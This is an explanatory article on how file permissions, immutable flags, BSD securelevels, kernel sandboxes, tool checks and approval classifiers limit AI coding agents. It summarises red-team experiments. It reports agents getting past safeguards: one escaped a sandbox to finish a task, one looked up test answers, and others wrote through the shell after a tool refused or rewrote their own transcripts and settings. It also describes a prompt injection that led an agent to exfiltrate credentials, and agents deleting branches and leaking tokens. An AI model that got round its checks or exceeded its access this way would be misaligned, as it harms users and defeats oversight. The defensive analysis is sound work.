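# File permissions, immutable files and sandboxes as safety limits on AI agents

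## What decides whether a program may change a file?

File permissions are the rules an operating system uses to decide who may read, change or run each file on a computer. Unix, the family of systems that includes Linux and macOS, has had them since the early 1970s, when many people shared one large machine and needed to keep out of each other's work. Immutable flags, which lock a file against any change, and sandboxes, which restrict what a running program can do, were added later for much the same purpose. People now let AI agents run commands on their computers, and an agent can change whatever the operating system lets its processes change, so these mechanisms now limit agents too.

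An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor and a command shell, in a loop to finish a task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern, in which a user states the task in ordinary language and the model works through it by calling one tool after another. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, finds the tool calls in that text, runs them and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are agents of this kind for programming.

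### From a tool call to the kernel

The kernel, the core of the operating system, decides whether a program may change a file. An ordinary program has no direct access to the disk, so it sends the kernel a request, known as a system call, which the kernel carries out or refuses. Each running program, or process, runs under a user account, which the system records as a number called the user ID. A process normally passes its user ID to any process it starts. Accounts can also belong to groups, which have their own IDs. According to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, the kernel determines what a process may do from its "effective" user and group IDs, which are usually those of the account that started it. The kernel waives nearly all file checks for root, the administrative account, which has user ID 0.

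Suppose a developer, Dana, starts a coding agent on her laptop and tells it to correct one line of the file /home/dana/project/app.conf. The model produces a tool call, a few lines of text that name the shell tool and give a command. The harness parses the text and starts a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, as a child process. The shell then starts an editing program as its own child. All three processes run under Dana's user ID. The editing program sends the kernel a request to open the file for writing.

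The kernel follows the file's path from left to right. According to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the process needs search permission on every folder along the way, and if any is missing, the attempt fails with the error "Permission denied". If a name is a symbolic link, an entry that points to another path, the kernel normally follows it (up to 40 links for a whole path) and checks the permissions of the file it finally reaches. It compares that file's owner and group with the process's user and group IDs to find which permission bits apply. If those bits allow writing, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a handle the process uses to write to the file. Otherwise, it returns an error, which the shell and harness pass back to the model as text.

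The operating system checks a file's permissions once, when a program opens the file. Later writes go through the file descriptor without another permission check, so tightening the permissions doesn't affect a process that already has the file open. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) advised scepticism towards any design that saves the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Anyone who wants file permissions to limit an agent should therefore set them before the agent starts.

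The kernel bases its decision only on the path and kind of access in the request and the user and group numbers of the process. It has no information about who thought of the change or why.

### Owners, groups and nine bits

Every file and folder has an owner, a group and a mode. The mode holds nine permission bits, in three sets of three: one set for the owner, one for members of the group, one for everybody else. Within a set the first bit grants reading, the second writing and the third execution, which means running the file as a program. On a folder the third bit grants search instead, the right to pass through to what is inside. People usually write a mode as three digits, one per set, and count 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. Mode 750 then comes apart like this:

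| Digit | Whom it covers | Sum | Meaning for a file | Meaning for a folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | the owner | 4 + 2 + 1 | read, change, run | list the names, add and remove names, pass through |
| 5 | members of the group | 4 + 1 | read, run | list the names, pass through |
| 0 | everybody else | 0 | nothing | nothing |

A folder is in effect a list of names, and write permission on it lets a program edit that list. Creating a file adds a name and deleting one removes a name, so both change the folder.

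For each request, the kernel uses only the first set of permission bits that applies to the process. If the process's user ID matches the file's owner, the kernel uses the owner's bits, even if the group's bits allow more access. With mode 070, other members of the file's group can read, write and execute it, but the owner can't until they change the mode.

The scheme is a compressed form of the more general access control list, which names everyone who may use an object. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a popular way to shorten such lists, using exactly three entries: the creator, one group and the world. Three entries are enough to separate Dana from her colleagues, but not to distinguish her text editor from her agent, since both run under the same user ID.

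Linux divides root's authority into separate powers, called capabilities, and the Linux manual pages list two that bypass file permission checks. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE bypasses all checks on reading, writing and searching, and allows execution if at least one of the file's three execute bits is on. CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH covers only reading files and reading and searching folders. A process under user ID 0 (root) ordinarily has both, so permission bits barely restrict an agent that runs as root.

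### A read-only file that the agent's account owns

Dana has a file, limits.json, that she does not want the agent to change. She sets its mode to 444, which gives everyone read permission and no one write permission. She owns the file and its folder, which has the common mode 755. The agent runs under her account.

A direct attempt to write fails because the process runs under the owner's user ID and the owner's digit is 4. But a process can change the mode if its effective user ID matches the file's owner or if it has special privileges, according to the POSIX Programmer's Manual's *chmod(3p)*, which describes Unix-like systems generally. The agent's shell runs as Dana, the file's owner, so it can restore the owner's write permission and then write as usual.

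Deleting a file requires even less. According to *unlink(2)* in the Linux manual pages, a process needs write access to the folder that contains the file's name, and the file's own mode doesn't matter. So the agent can also delete limits.json and create a new file with the same name. For any program that looks the file up by name, this has the same effect as editing it.

Ownership is what makes the difference, and it has to be right in two places. With the file at mode 444, the folder at 755 and the agent still running as Dana, there are four combinations:

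| Owner of the file | Owner of the folder | Can the agent write to the file? | Can it change the mode? | Can it delete or replace the file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Dana | yes, after changing the mode | yes | yes |
| Dana | root | yes, after changing the mode | yes | no |
| root | Dana | no | no | yes |
| root | root | no | no | no |

People tend to overlook the third combination, in which root owns the file but the agent can write to the folder. The agent can't change the file's contents, but it can rename the file or put another in its place. Even when root owns both the file and the folder, permissions on the folders above still matter, because an account that can write to the parent folder can replace the whole folder with a different one.

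Unix has a partial remedy called the sticky bit, which can be set on a folder. In a sticky folder, only the file's owner, the folder's owner or a privileged process may delete a file. This helps where many accounts share a folder, such as the system's temporary directory. It does not help Dana, whose account owns the folder. Immutable flags and read-only filesystems are stronger. With either in force, the kernel refuses to delete the file, whoever owns it, and also refuses to change its mode, as the Arch Linux chmod page documents.

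The read-only setting still prevents accidents. A command aimed at the wrong file fails instead of overwriting it, and an agent that receives "Permission denied" may well stop and report the problem. Saltzer and Schroeder classed such features as mistake prevention and excluded them from their definition of protection. They thought these features can make it likely that a breach was deliberate, but that it would be wrong to credit them with any security. The line between accident and deliberate act is less clear for an agent than it was for a person at a terminal in 1975. A model that treats the error as an obstacle to its task can remove the read-only setting in the next step without any malicious intent.

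### Controls that the owner cannot change

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that reading file X's permissions is not enough to tell whether a user, say O'Hara, could ever gain access to it. One also has to check whether O'Hara can change those permissions, then whether O'Hara can change the rule about who may change them, and so on. In Dana's case, the protection fails at the second step, because the permissions can be changed. The same method works for any limit on an agent that can rewrite part of its surroundings. One traces the limit to where the computer stores it, then to whatever controls that place, and continues until reaching something the agent's processes cannot alter. If there is no such thing, the limit depends on the agent's cooperation.

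Permission bits are a discretionary control, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as one where the creator of an object may change who has access to it. Under mandatory control, which they called "nondiscretionary", an administrator sets a policy that owners cannot change. The best-known example is SELinux, an extension of the Linux kernel. It labels every process and file, and the kernel checks each request against a central policy that specifies what processes with one label may do to files with another. The permission bits and the policy must both allow a request. If Dana gave her own file mode 777, which grants everyone full access, the kernel would still refuse any process whose label the policy does not allow. Because processes have their own labels, the policy can also treat two programs run by the same user differently, which the nine permission bits cannot do.

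Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for mandatory control was the risk from borrowed programs, rather than distrust of staff. Organisations needed to run complicated programs from outside suppliers on real data, but could not afford to audit them all or write their own. A borrowed program that runs with the borrower's identity can do anything the borrower can, including opening the borrower's files to others. The remedy was to confine the program so that it had no discretion over access. An agent is an extreme case of a borrowed program. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, there is no fixed code to examine beforehand, because the agent in effect composes new programs as it works.

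The standard rule for how much a program should be able to do is the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder defended the principle mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, which do less harm in a program that holds fewer permissions. It also helps anyone who later investigates the misuse of a privilege, because fewer programs could have misused it.

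Least privilege is about how much access to grant. A separate matter is whether the mechanism that enforces the grant deserves trust, and there the usual yardstick is three years older. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel that the US Air Force had convened because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel's complaint about the commercial systems of the day was that their designers had assumed a benign environment, so that the existing controls contained accidents and errors and little else. As a remedy the report proposed the reference monitor, a check that compares every access by any program with a list of what that program's user may do. Three requirements apply to the mechanism that carries out the check:

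- It must be tamper-proof. If the checked program can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
- It must run on every access. If some group of programs is exempt, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell machine and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which partly met the requirements. But most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting on a user's behalf, which broke the second requirement. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

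A current Linux kernel does well on two of the three requirements. A process running under an ordinary account cannot alter the kernel, barring bugs, and can open files only through it. The kernel fails the size requirement by a wide margin, because it has tens of millions of lines of source code. Confidence in the kernel comes from decades of people attacking and repairing it, which is real evidence but not the proof that Anderson's panel wanted. When a process has root's full powers, the kernel normally fails the first requirement too, because root can load new code into it.

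### Whose permissions an agent holds

Agents usually start with broad authority, the opposite of least privilege. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared coding agents with operating systems and concluded that whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the host user, whether it was prompted by the user's request, a web page or a downloaded extension. The title refers figuratively to the processor mode in which a kernel runs. The agent's processes run in the ordinary mode, and the kernel checks their file requests as it does those of any other process. The comparison applies inside the agent, which has no lower level of authority for material that deserves less trust. Li and colleagues found that 65 of 116 protective and functional mechanisms in standard operating-system textbooks had no counterpart in agents, and most of those 65 were protections.

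The agent has broad access partly because it inherits Dana's user ID. She starts the harness, the harness starts the shell, and both run under her ID unless somebody arranges otherwise. The agent also has this access because it needs it to be useful. A coding agent has to read a project, edit it, install what it needs and run the result. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says such agents would be of limited use without access to the user's files, shell and network.

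Least privilege is also hard to apply to agents. The developer of an ordinary application knows its purpose and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to post a comment on one entry in a project's issue tracker, for which it should have write access to that comment box and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same entry, the agent needs different permissions. Somebody or something has to work out the right permissions from a sentence of English. It is easier to give the agent all of the user's permissions, and this is what happens by default.

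In security, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has is called its blast radius. For Dana's agent, that includes every file her account can write, including her other projects, her family photographs and the backup drive if it is plugged in. It also includes everything her account can read, such as passwords and access keys. Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. The company says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and gain more access.

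### Three sources of harm and one limit

Anthropic traces such damage to the user, the model or an outside attacker. The user may be malicious or merely careless, for example by approving a destructive command without understanding it. The model may do something harmful that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company adds that better models make fewer plain mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody wrote down. An outsider may attack the software around the model by conventional means, or may use prompt injection, which is placing text in material that the agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions.

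Defences that depend on judgement have to treat these causes separately. Training can make a model less prone to error, but it does not make the user more careful, and a filter for hostile web pages cannot catch a harmful instruction that the user types. The kernel can enforce a limit without identifying the cause, because it receives the same request to open a file in all three cases and refuses it in the same way.

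In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher playing the attacker persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a ready-made prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The failure is hard to attribute to one cause, because the employee was careless, the model did not object, and an outsider had planned the attack. The model's own defences depend on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, through a block on the outgoing connection and a file boundary that kept the credentials out of the agent's reach. The exercise tested a single prompt under staged conditions, so its result is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general.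 The case for the file boundary does not depend on that rate, because a process must be able to read the credentials before it can send them.

The kernel limits what processes can do to a file, but the user of a personal laptop can usually obtain root's powers and lift that limit. Dana can make root the owner of limits.json today and take the file back tomorrow because the agent keeps reporting errors, or she can restart the agent with administrator rights to get past them. The limit holds against a careless user only as long as removing it takes a separate act outside the agent, and against a malicious user only where somebody else administers the machine.

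## Can instructions, tool checks or approval dialogs enforce the limits?

Suppose Dana wants her agent to write only inside /home/dana/project. She could try to enforce this in four ways. She can write the rule into the agent's instructions. The harness can check the path whenever the model uses the file-editing tool. A person, or a second model, can approve each action before it runs. Or the kernel can refuse any write outside that directory. The first three take less work to set up. The table compares all four against Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor.

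| Where the rule is | Does it apply to every access? | Is it out of the agent's reach? | Can anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | no, the model may not follow it | no, other text in the same input can override it | no |
| One tool's code | only to accesses through that tool | only if the agent cannot write to the harness's files | usually, since the check is short |
| A human or model approver | only to actions that trigger a request | in part, since the agent supplies the text under review | no |
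| The kernel | yes, for files | yes, without root's powers and barring bugs | the policy yes, the kernel's own code no |

### Rules in the prompt

An instruction such as "never write outside the project folder" is part of the model's input, along with the user's request, file contents and earlier tool results. The model generates its next tool call from all of this text, and no separate software checks the call against the instruction. Li and colleagues concluded that such a rule fails all three requirements because the model may not follow it, hostile text in the same input may override it, and nobody can establish its effect by inspecting the neural network. Researchers have trained models to rank some instructions above others, but Li and colleagues judged that this training only partly meets the first requirement and does not meet the other two.

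Such defences can still stop most attacks. Anthropic reports that, on one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. An attacker can usually try more than once. Repeated attempts do not weaken a file permission in this way, because the kernel returns the same result each time it receives an identical request.

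### Why a check in the file tool does not bind the shell

A path check inside a tool is ordinary code, so it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but it covers only that tool. If the model uses the file tool to write to Dana's home folder, outside the workspace, the check rejects the path and the tool returns an error. The model can then write the same file through the shell tool, where the check doesn't run, and the kernel allows it because the shell runs as Dana. A kernel sandbox restricts the shell process itself, and every program the shell starts inherits the restriction.

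Li and colleagues tested this difference as part of their comparison of agents with operating systems. They had looked for counterparts to the 116 textbook mechanisms in agents' documentation, source code and research literature. Besides the 65 that were missing, they found:

- 11 that had carried over with essentially the same behaviour. Seven of these are ordinary functions, such as reading files. The other four are protections: separate memory for each process, virtual machines, sandboxes, and hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set events. All four act at the border between the agent and its host.
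- 26 that they called degraded, where the function exists but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids. They considered this the most dangerous group, because the system appears protected.
- 14 that exist in a different form, such as an activity log that the agent itself can rewrite.

The count of 65 is uncertain because Li and colleagues reached 84 of their verdicts by analysing documentation and design, without a test or a published measurement, and "missing" means only that they found nothing. They also assessed only the protection inside the agent, so an agent in a virtual machine gets the same score as one running directly on a laptop. The count is therefore little help in judging how exposed the user's files are when a sandbox surrounds the agent.

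Li and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by running thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the mechanisms. Sixteen results matched the earlier analysis, seven made it more precise and two changed a verdict from missing to degraded. Each run used a fresh container, an isolated environment on a shared kernel, with no internet access and no user present. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of a model, which showed whether the harness would block an action regardless of what a model decided. In others, gpt-6.1-sol chose the actions in all three products, usually in five runs per condition.

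The first experiment was an attempt to write a harmless marker file outside the workspace. Li and colleagues tried it in each product's default mode, in an intermediate mode for edits, and in bypass mode, which switches permission checks off. In the scripted runs the outcome depended on the mode:

| Product | Barrier in default and edits modes | File tool in bypass mode | Shell in bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
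| Codex CLI | kernel sandbox, which held | wrote the file | wrote the file |
| Claude Code | approval prompt, which held | wrote the file | wrote the file |
| Gemini CLI | path check in the file tool | refused | wrote the file |

Li and colleagues summarise this as a shell command getting past all three kinds of check, which is too strong for Codex CLI. Its operating-system sandbox was on in the default and edits modes, and it stopped the write in both. The shell succeeded only in bypass mode, where the sandbox was not in force. Claude Code and Gemini CLI also offer operating-system sandboxes, but the barriers reported for them in the experiment were an approval prompt and a path check. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a shell can escape a kernel sandbox, and the one such sandbox it tested worked. Because no user was present to answer Claude Code's approval prompt, that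 result shows that the write did not go ahead without approval, but not how a person would have answered.

Gemini CLI gives the clearest case of a tool-level check failing. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had refused. The model had been told to write that file and showed no sign of hostile intent; it was finishing its task another way. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to 57%. This uncertainty matters little for the scripted result, which does not depend on what a model chooses. Applying the path rule to the process would fix the problem, because the rule would then cover the shell as well.

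Network access showed the same pattern. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI blocked requests to an internal host, but a shell command reached it in both products and in Codex CLI. When the real model controlled the agent, it reached the host in five of five runs under Codex CLI, one of five under Gemini CLI and none under Claude Code, where it never tried. All three products used the same model. Li and colleagues suspect that differences in system prompts and tools caused the variation, though they did not separate the effects of the two.

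### Records, sub-agents and stop commands

Several other experiments tested software features that people might rely on as limits. A user may tell a misbehaving agent to stop a task, but Claude Code's stop command left the process running even though it reported success and removed the task from its list. Codex CLI stopped the right process, and Gemini CLI had no stop tool. In all 45 runs with a sub-agent, a second agent that the first one starts for part of a job, the sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could, although users might expect it to have fewer permissions.

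The agents' records were also weak as evidence or as controls. Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts in bypass mode. When Li and colleagues added a forged entry in the right format and resumed the session, all three products loaded it as a user message, in 24 of 24 runs. However, the permission mode did not carry over from the old session. Each product could also write to its own settings file in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could do so in edits mode too. The experiment did not test whether the products would act on the changed settings.

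Separate user accounts would have prevented another of the failures. Programs often receive passwords and access keys as environment variables, which are named values set when a process starts. A process could read the environment variables of any other process under the same user, because the kernel treats the two as equally trusted. The model printed such a secret in nine of fifteen runs when asked to read it, but masked the value every time under Gemini CLI.

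### Lists of forbidden commands

Many harnesses let the user list commands that the agent may not run. The harness compares the text of each command with the patterns on the list, but differently worded commands can have the same effect. If Dana forbids the standard delete command, a short script can still delete a file, and so can the clean-up step of a build tool or a program the agent has written. Li and colleagues compared such rules with seccomp, a Linux filter on the system calls (requests to the kernel) that a process may make, and rated the rules as degraded for this reason. There are practically unlimited ways to write a deletion, but nearly all of them end in one of a few system calls, so a rule at that level does not depend on how the command is worded.

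A list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the harness blocks any command the list leaves out. But a coding agent needs to run tests and build programs, and permission to run a test is in practice permission to run any code someone puts in it. Command lists still help against accidental mistakes, just as a read-only setting does on a file that the agent's account owns.

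### Approval by a person

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. It also says that within weeks it saw what it calls approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number grows.

The 93% approval rate is not enough to show fatigue, because most things a coding agent asks to do are probably harmless, and a perfectly careful user might approve nearly as many. The share of harmful requests that users approve would settle the matter, but Anthropic does not give it. Its usage data show that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. Anthropic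 doubts that this will last, because it depends on users noticing when the agent drifts, which becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in groups.

Even an attentive person may not know what a command will do, because its effect may depend on a script they haven't opened. A human approver also falls short of Anderson's standard, because only some actions trigger a dialog and nobody can verify in advance what a tired person will accept. Anthropic's first remedy was an operating-system sandbox, which removed most of the prompts by letting the agent act freely within fixed boundaries. Some developers instead turned the prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that can have destructive results and is suitable only in an isolated environment.

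### Approval by another model

Auto mode is Anthropic's alternative to both. A second model, the classifier, reviews each tool call before it runs. It targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent normally looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

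In May 2026 Anthropic reported that the classifier missed about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent takes initiative the user did not intend. The classifier wrongly blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands. At these rates, in a hypothetical session of 1,000 actions, ten of them overeager, it would stop about eight of the ten and about four of the 990 harmless ones. If its misses were independent, the chance of stopping all ten would be 0.83^10, or about 16%. Real misses probably cluster, since a classifier that misjudges one action is likely to misjudge similar ones. Even so, an 83% catch rate is useful for reducing accidents, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular file will survive.

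Li and colleagues tested what happens when the approving model fails. They sent Claude Code's classifier and a similar reviewer in Codex CLI five kinds of failed reply, including malformed answers and dropped connections. All ten combinations blocked the action, but only after one to three minutes of retries. They then used gpt-6.1-sol as the approver for harmless actions. Codex CLI's reviewer approved 30 of 30 and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. In the one refusal, the approver misclassified work on a harmless test file as irreversible destruction, and the refusal message told the agent that it might try another tool.

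Both approvers read the text of the action, which the agent had written. Codex CLI's reviewer also received the agent's justification and output from its tools, and the harness stored the verdict in a file that the agent could write. Hostile text that influenced the agent could therefore influence the approver too. Li and colleagues did not try to make an approver accept a harmful action, so their experiment shows that approvers are exposed to this influence but not how easily an attacker could exploit it. Review also adds to the cost of running an agent, because model providers charge by the token (a unit of text). Each reviewed action used between 30,000 and 180,000 input tokens in Claude Code, against about 6,000 in Codex CLI.

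### Four assistants under attack

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied a different class of agent in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They tested OpenClaw and similar general assistants, which run on the user's own machine, answer messages and install extensions written by strangers. They excluded coding agents on the grounds that those run in more tightly controlled environments. They set up a virtual machine for each assistant and restored a clean copy before every attack. A monitor attached to the kernel recorded what the assistant's processes did, so the results did not depend on the assistant's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

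| Assistant | Design | Successful attacks, of those that applied | Successes among the five attacks on sandboxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | many features, no sandbox by default | 16 of 16 | 5 |
| IronClaw | security-focused rewrite that runs tools in a sandbox | 7 of 12 | 1 |
| Nanobot | small code base, tested with its optional sandbox on | 7 of 15 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 of 16 | 1 |

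The most informative comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, because NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw without modifying it. All five attacks on sandboxing worked on OpenClaw, including overwriting the assistant's code and reading credentials from the user's home folder. Only one of the five, stealing the system prompt, worked on NemoClaw. The wrapper did much less to stop attacks that stayed inside the assistant. One person who could message NemoClaw could still obtain a secret that another person had given it, because both conversations were inside the same boundary.

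Pirch and colleagues traced many of the failures to a lack of separation. In all four assistants, the code that controlled file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. The assistants also kept the model's security guidance in text files, which later text could override. OpenClaw's audit feature had the same weakness as a command list, because it recognised one risky function only when the programmer had written the call on a single line.

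These results came from one open model, Qwen3.5-122b. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 succeeded, and none of the five on sandboxing did. They warn against relying on this result, because they had not adapted the attacks to the new model and a simple prompt injection had overcome a refusal by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The change of model made little difference on IronClaw, where six of the seven earlier attacks still succeeded. Still, the large drop for OpenClaw suggests that a better model can prevent much harm where the software around it prevents none.

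### What these layers can judge and the kernel cannot

Unlike the kernel, the weaker layers can take account of what the user wanted. In an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, Anthropic records that one misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. The kernel on the engineer's machine cannot tell a wanted branch deletion from an unwanted one, because the same program sends the same network request with the same credentials in both cases. The difference is in the conversation, which an approver can read.

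If Dana asks the agent to clear out old test results and it deletes a week of her notes from the same local folder, every deletion is within its permissions. A stricter file rule could protect the notes only if she had thought of it beforehand. An approver might notice that the notes have nothing to do with the request.

The experiments by Li and colleagues give some support to this view. They changed files after an agent had read them but before it wrote to them, to see whether it would overwrite the newer version. Most of the tools had no check against this, yet the real model preserved the other change in all 99 valid runs, usually by reading the file again. The model's habits protected the files where the tools did not, but a different model might not have the same habits, and they might not carry over to a less familiar task.

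Some actions also have no sandbox around them, because the agent works through a remote service or the user's system does not support one. Anthropic says the model layer then has to make up for the missing boundary, and that this is the purpose of auto mode. Where a sandbox is available, it advises running auto mode inside it and not treating the classifier as a substitute.

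## What does making a file immutable guarantee?

While a file's immutable flag is set, the kernel blocks all changes to the file, even by root. The filesystem stores the flag with the file, separately from the nine permission bits, and owning the file is not enough to remove it. By contrast, an agent that runs under Dana's account can undo the read-only setting on her limits.json, because her account owns the file. Root can remove the immutable flag, so how well the flag limits an agent depends on the privileges of the agent's processes.

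### What the kernel refuses

Linux administrators set the immutable flag with the command chattr. According to Ubuntu's chattr manual page, nobody can delete or rename an immutable file, give it a second name or open it for writing. The Linux manual page *FS_IOC_SETFLAGS(2const)* adds that its permissions, timestamps and owner cannot change either. Dana's agent gets an error if it tries to restore write permission on a flagged limits.json, or to delete the file and create a new one, even though Dana owns the file and the folder.

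A second flag, append-only, lets programs write to a file only by adding to the end. On a folder, it lets them create new files but not remove or rename existing ones. The flag suits logs. It would have stopped the agents in Li and colleagues' experiments from rewriting their session transcripts, but not from adding a forged entry at the end.

Setting or clearing either flag takes a Linux capability called CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE, which root normally has and other accounts don't. According to the kernel source code in Android KVM's *file attr*, the kernel compares the flags a process requests with those the file already has, and refuses to change the immutable or append-only flag unless the process holds the capability. The process must also own the file or hold CAP_FOWNER, which waives the ownership requirement, and the file must be on a writable mount (a filesystem attached at some point in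 the folder tree). Owning the file therefore isn't enough for Dana to lock it, and she has to use root's powers briefly.

Not every filesystem supports the flags. Ubuntu's page refers readers to the manuals for ext4, XFS, Btrfs and F2FS, four common Linux filesystems. It also warns that ext4 accepts some other flags, such as the one for secure deletion, but ignores them. Anyone relying on the immutable flag should therefore test it by trying to write to the file. Filesystems had their own copies of the capability check until a merge by Torvalds for Linux 5.3 moved several of them to a shared one. Some, including bcachefs, still have their own, as a 2025 discussion of LTP's *ioctl_ficlone03* shows. Alibaba Group's *FS QA Test No. 545* (2019), a standard filesystem test, checks that a process without the capability cannot set the flags.

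### Programs that already have the file open

Suppose Dana sets the immutable flag on limits.json while one of the agent's programs has the file open for writing. For most of the flag's history, that program could keep writing to it, because the kernel checked the flag only when a program opened the file. In a patch archived by Openwall (2019), the kernel developer Darrick Wong wrote that a program with the file open "still can change the file contents".

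Wong (2019), in *vfs*, proposed enforcing the flag on every write, for all filesystems at once. Christoph Hellwig objected that the flag had never worked that way on Linux, where it originated, and that people seldom set it on a file in active use. Wong answered that Theodore Ts'o, who maintains ext4, regarded the old behaviour as a 25-year-old bug. Another developer thought some programs might depend on the old behaviour. A program could flag a file just after creating it and keep writing, so that no other process could interfere and a crash could not leave the file unflagged. One reviewer saw no strong reason to prefer either behaviour, as long as somebody documented it.

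In *Implementing fully immutable files*, epa (2019), a reader of the news site LWN, pointed out that "read-only" can mean either that you may not write to the file or that nobody will change it. Permission bits express the first meaning, under which a program can reasonably keep the access it already had. Someone who locks a file against an agent usually wants a guarantee that nobody will change it.

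In June 2019, Ts'o (2019) changed *ext4* to refuse writes to an immutable file even from programs that had already opened it or mapped it into memory. The change added no such check for append-only files. Ts'o expected a check for all filesystems to follow, but Ubuntu's page warns, with no exception for ext4, that neither flag affects files already open. The safe course is to set both flags before the agent starts, as with permission bits.

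### The file and the path to it

The immutable flag applies to the file, not to the path programs use to find it, so the folders above the file matter, as they do with root ownership. Suppose Dana has made only the file /home/dana/project/config/limits.json immutable. Dana's account can still rename the config folder and put another in its place. Programs that use the original path will then no longer read the locked file, even though it is unchanged.

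Making config immutable as well prevents this, since nobody can then rename the folder or change the names inside it. But the same weakness exists one level up, in project. Making project immutable would stop anyone from creating or deleting files at its top level, which would get in the way of most programming. The problem repeats in each parent folder until /home, which root owns, so Dana's account cannot rename /home/dana.

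Keeping limits.json in a folder such as /etc is simpler, because root owns every folder on the path. The immutable flag is then needed only to guard against mistakes by root. Neither root's ownership nor the flag helps if the agent can change a setting that controls where a program looks for limits.json.

### Taking the power away from root

The BSD systems, a branch of the Unix family that includes FreeBSD, NetBSD and OpenBSD, can stop even root from clearing a flag. Their system immutable and append-only flags are similar to Linux's, but a kernel setting called the securelevel controls whether root can clear them. Root can do so at level 0, but nobody can at level 1. According to FreeBSD's *security* manual page, any root process can raise the level but no process can lower it. On NetBSD and OpenBSD, only init, the first process the kernel starts, can lower it. To change a locked file,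 an administrator normally restarts the machine in single-user mode, a maintenance state where the level is 0.

A flag is stored as data on a disk, so the kernel also has to block other ways of changing it. At level 1, it refuses writes to the raw disk beneath any mounted filesystem, which root could otherwise use to alter the flag directly. It also protects its own memory and, on FreeBSD and NetBSD, refuses to load new modules. Level 2 extends the ban on raw writes to every disk, mounted or not. OpenBSD's *securelevel* page describes level 2 as a last line of defence in case someone takes over the root account.

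The weak point is start-up, when the system runs ordinary programs and scripts at security level 0 or lower before raising the level. The NetBSD manual page *SECMODEL_SECURELEVEL(9)* (Efrat, 2019) therefore requires that nobody be able to modify the kernel, those programs and scripts, or any data or configuration file they use after they have run. If an administrator protects the kernel but forgets one start-up script, a root process can change that script, and the changed version will run at the next restart before the level rises. The administrator can prevent this by making the script and the folders on its path immutable.

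Finding every such file is hard, which may partly explain why O'Reilly's *System Security Profiles and Kernel Security (Securelevels)*, from a book on FreeBSD 6, called securelevels ineffectual. It also noted that FreeBSD had dropped them from its standard installation. However, OpenBSD runs at level 1 by default, and Beckhoff documents securelevels as an option on its industrial controllers.

On Linux, an administrator can get a similar effect for a single process and everything it starts. Every process has a bounding set, which limits the capabilities it can gain by running another program. Without that limit, according to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, a process can regain a capability it has dropped by running a program that always runs as root, such as sudo. Dana can start the agent with CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE missing from both its current capabilities and its bounding set, and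 keep the capability for her own administrative shell.

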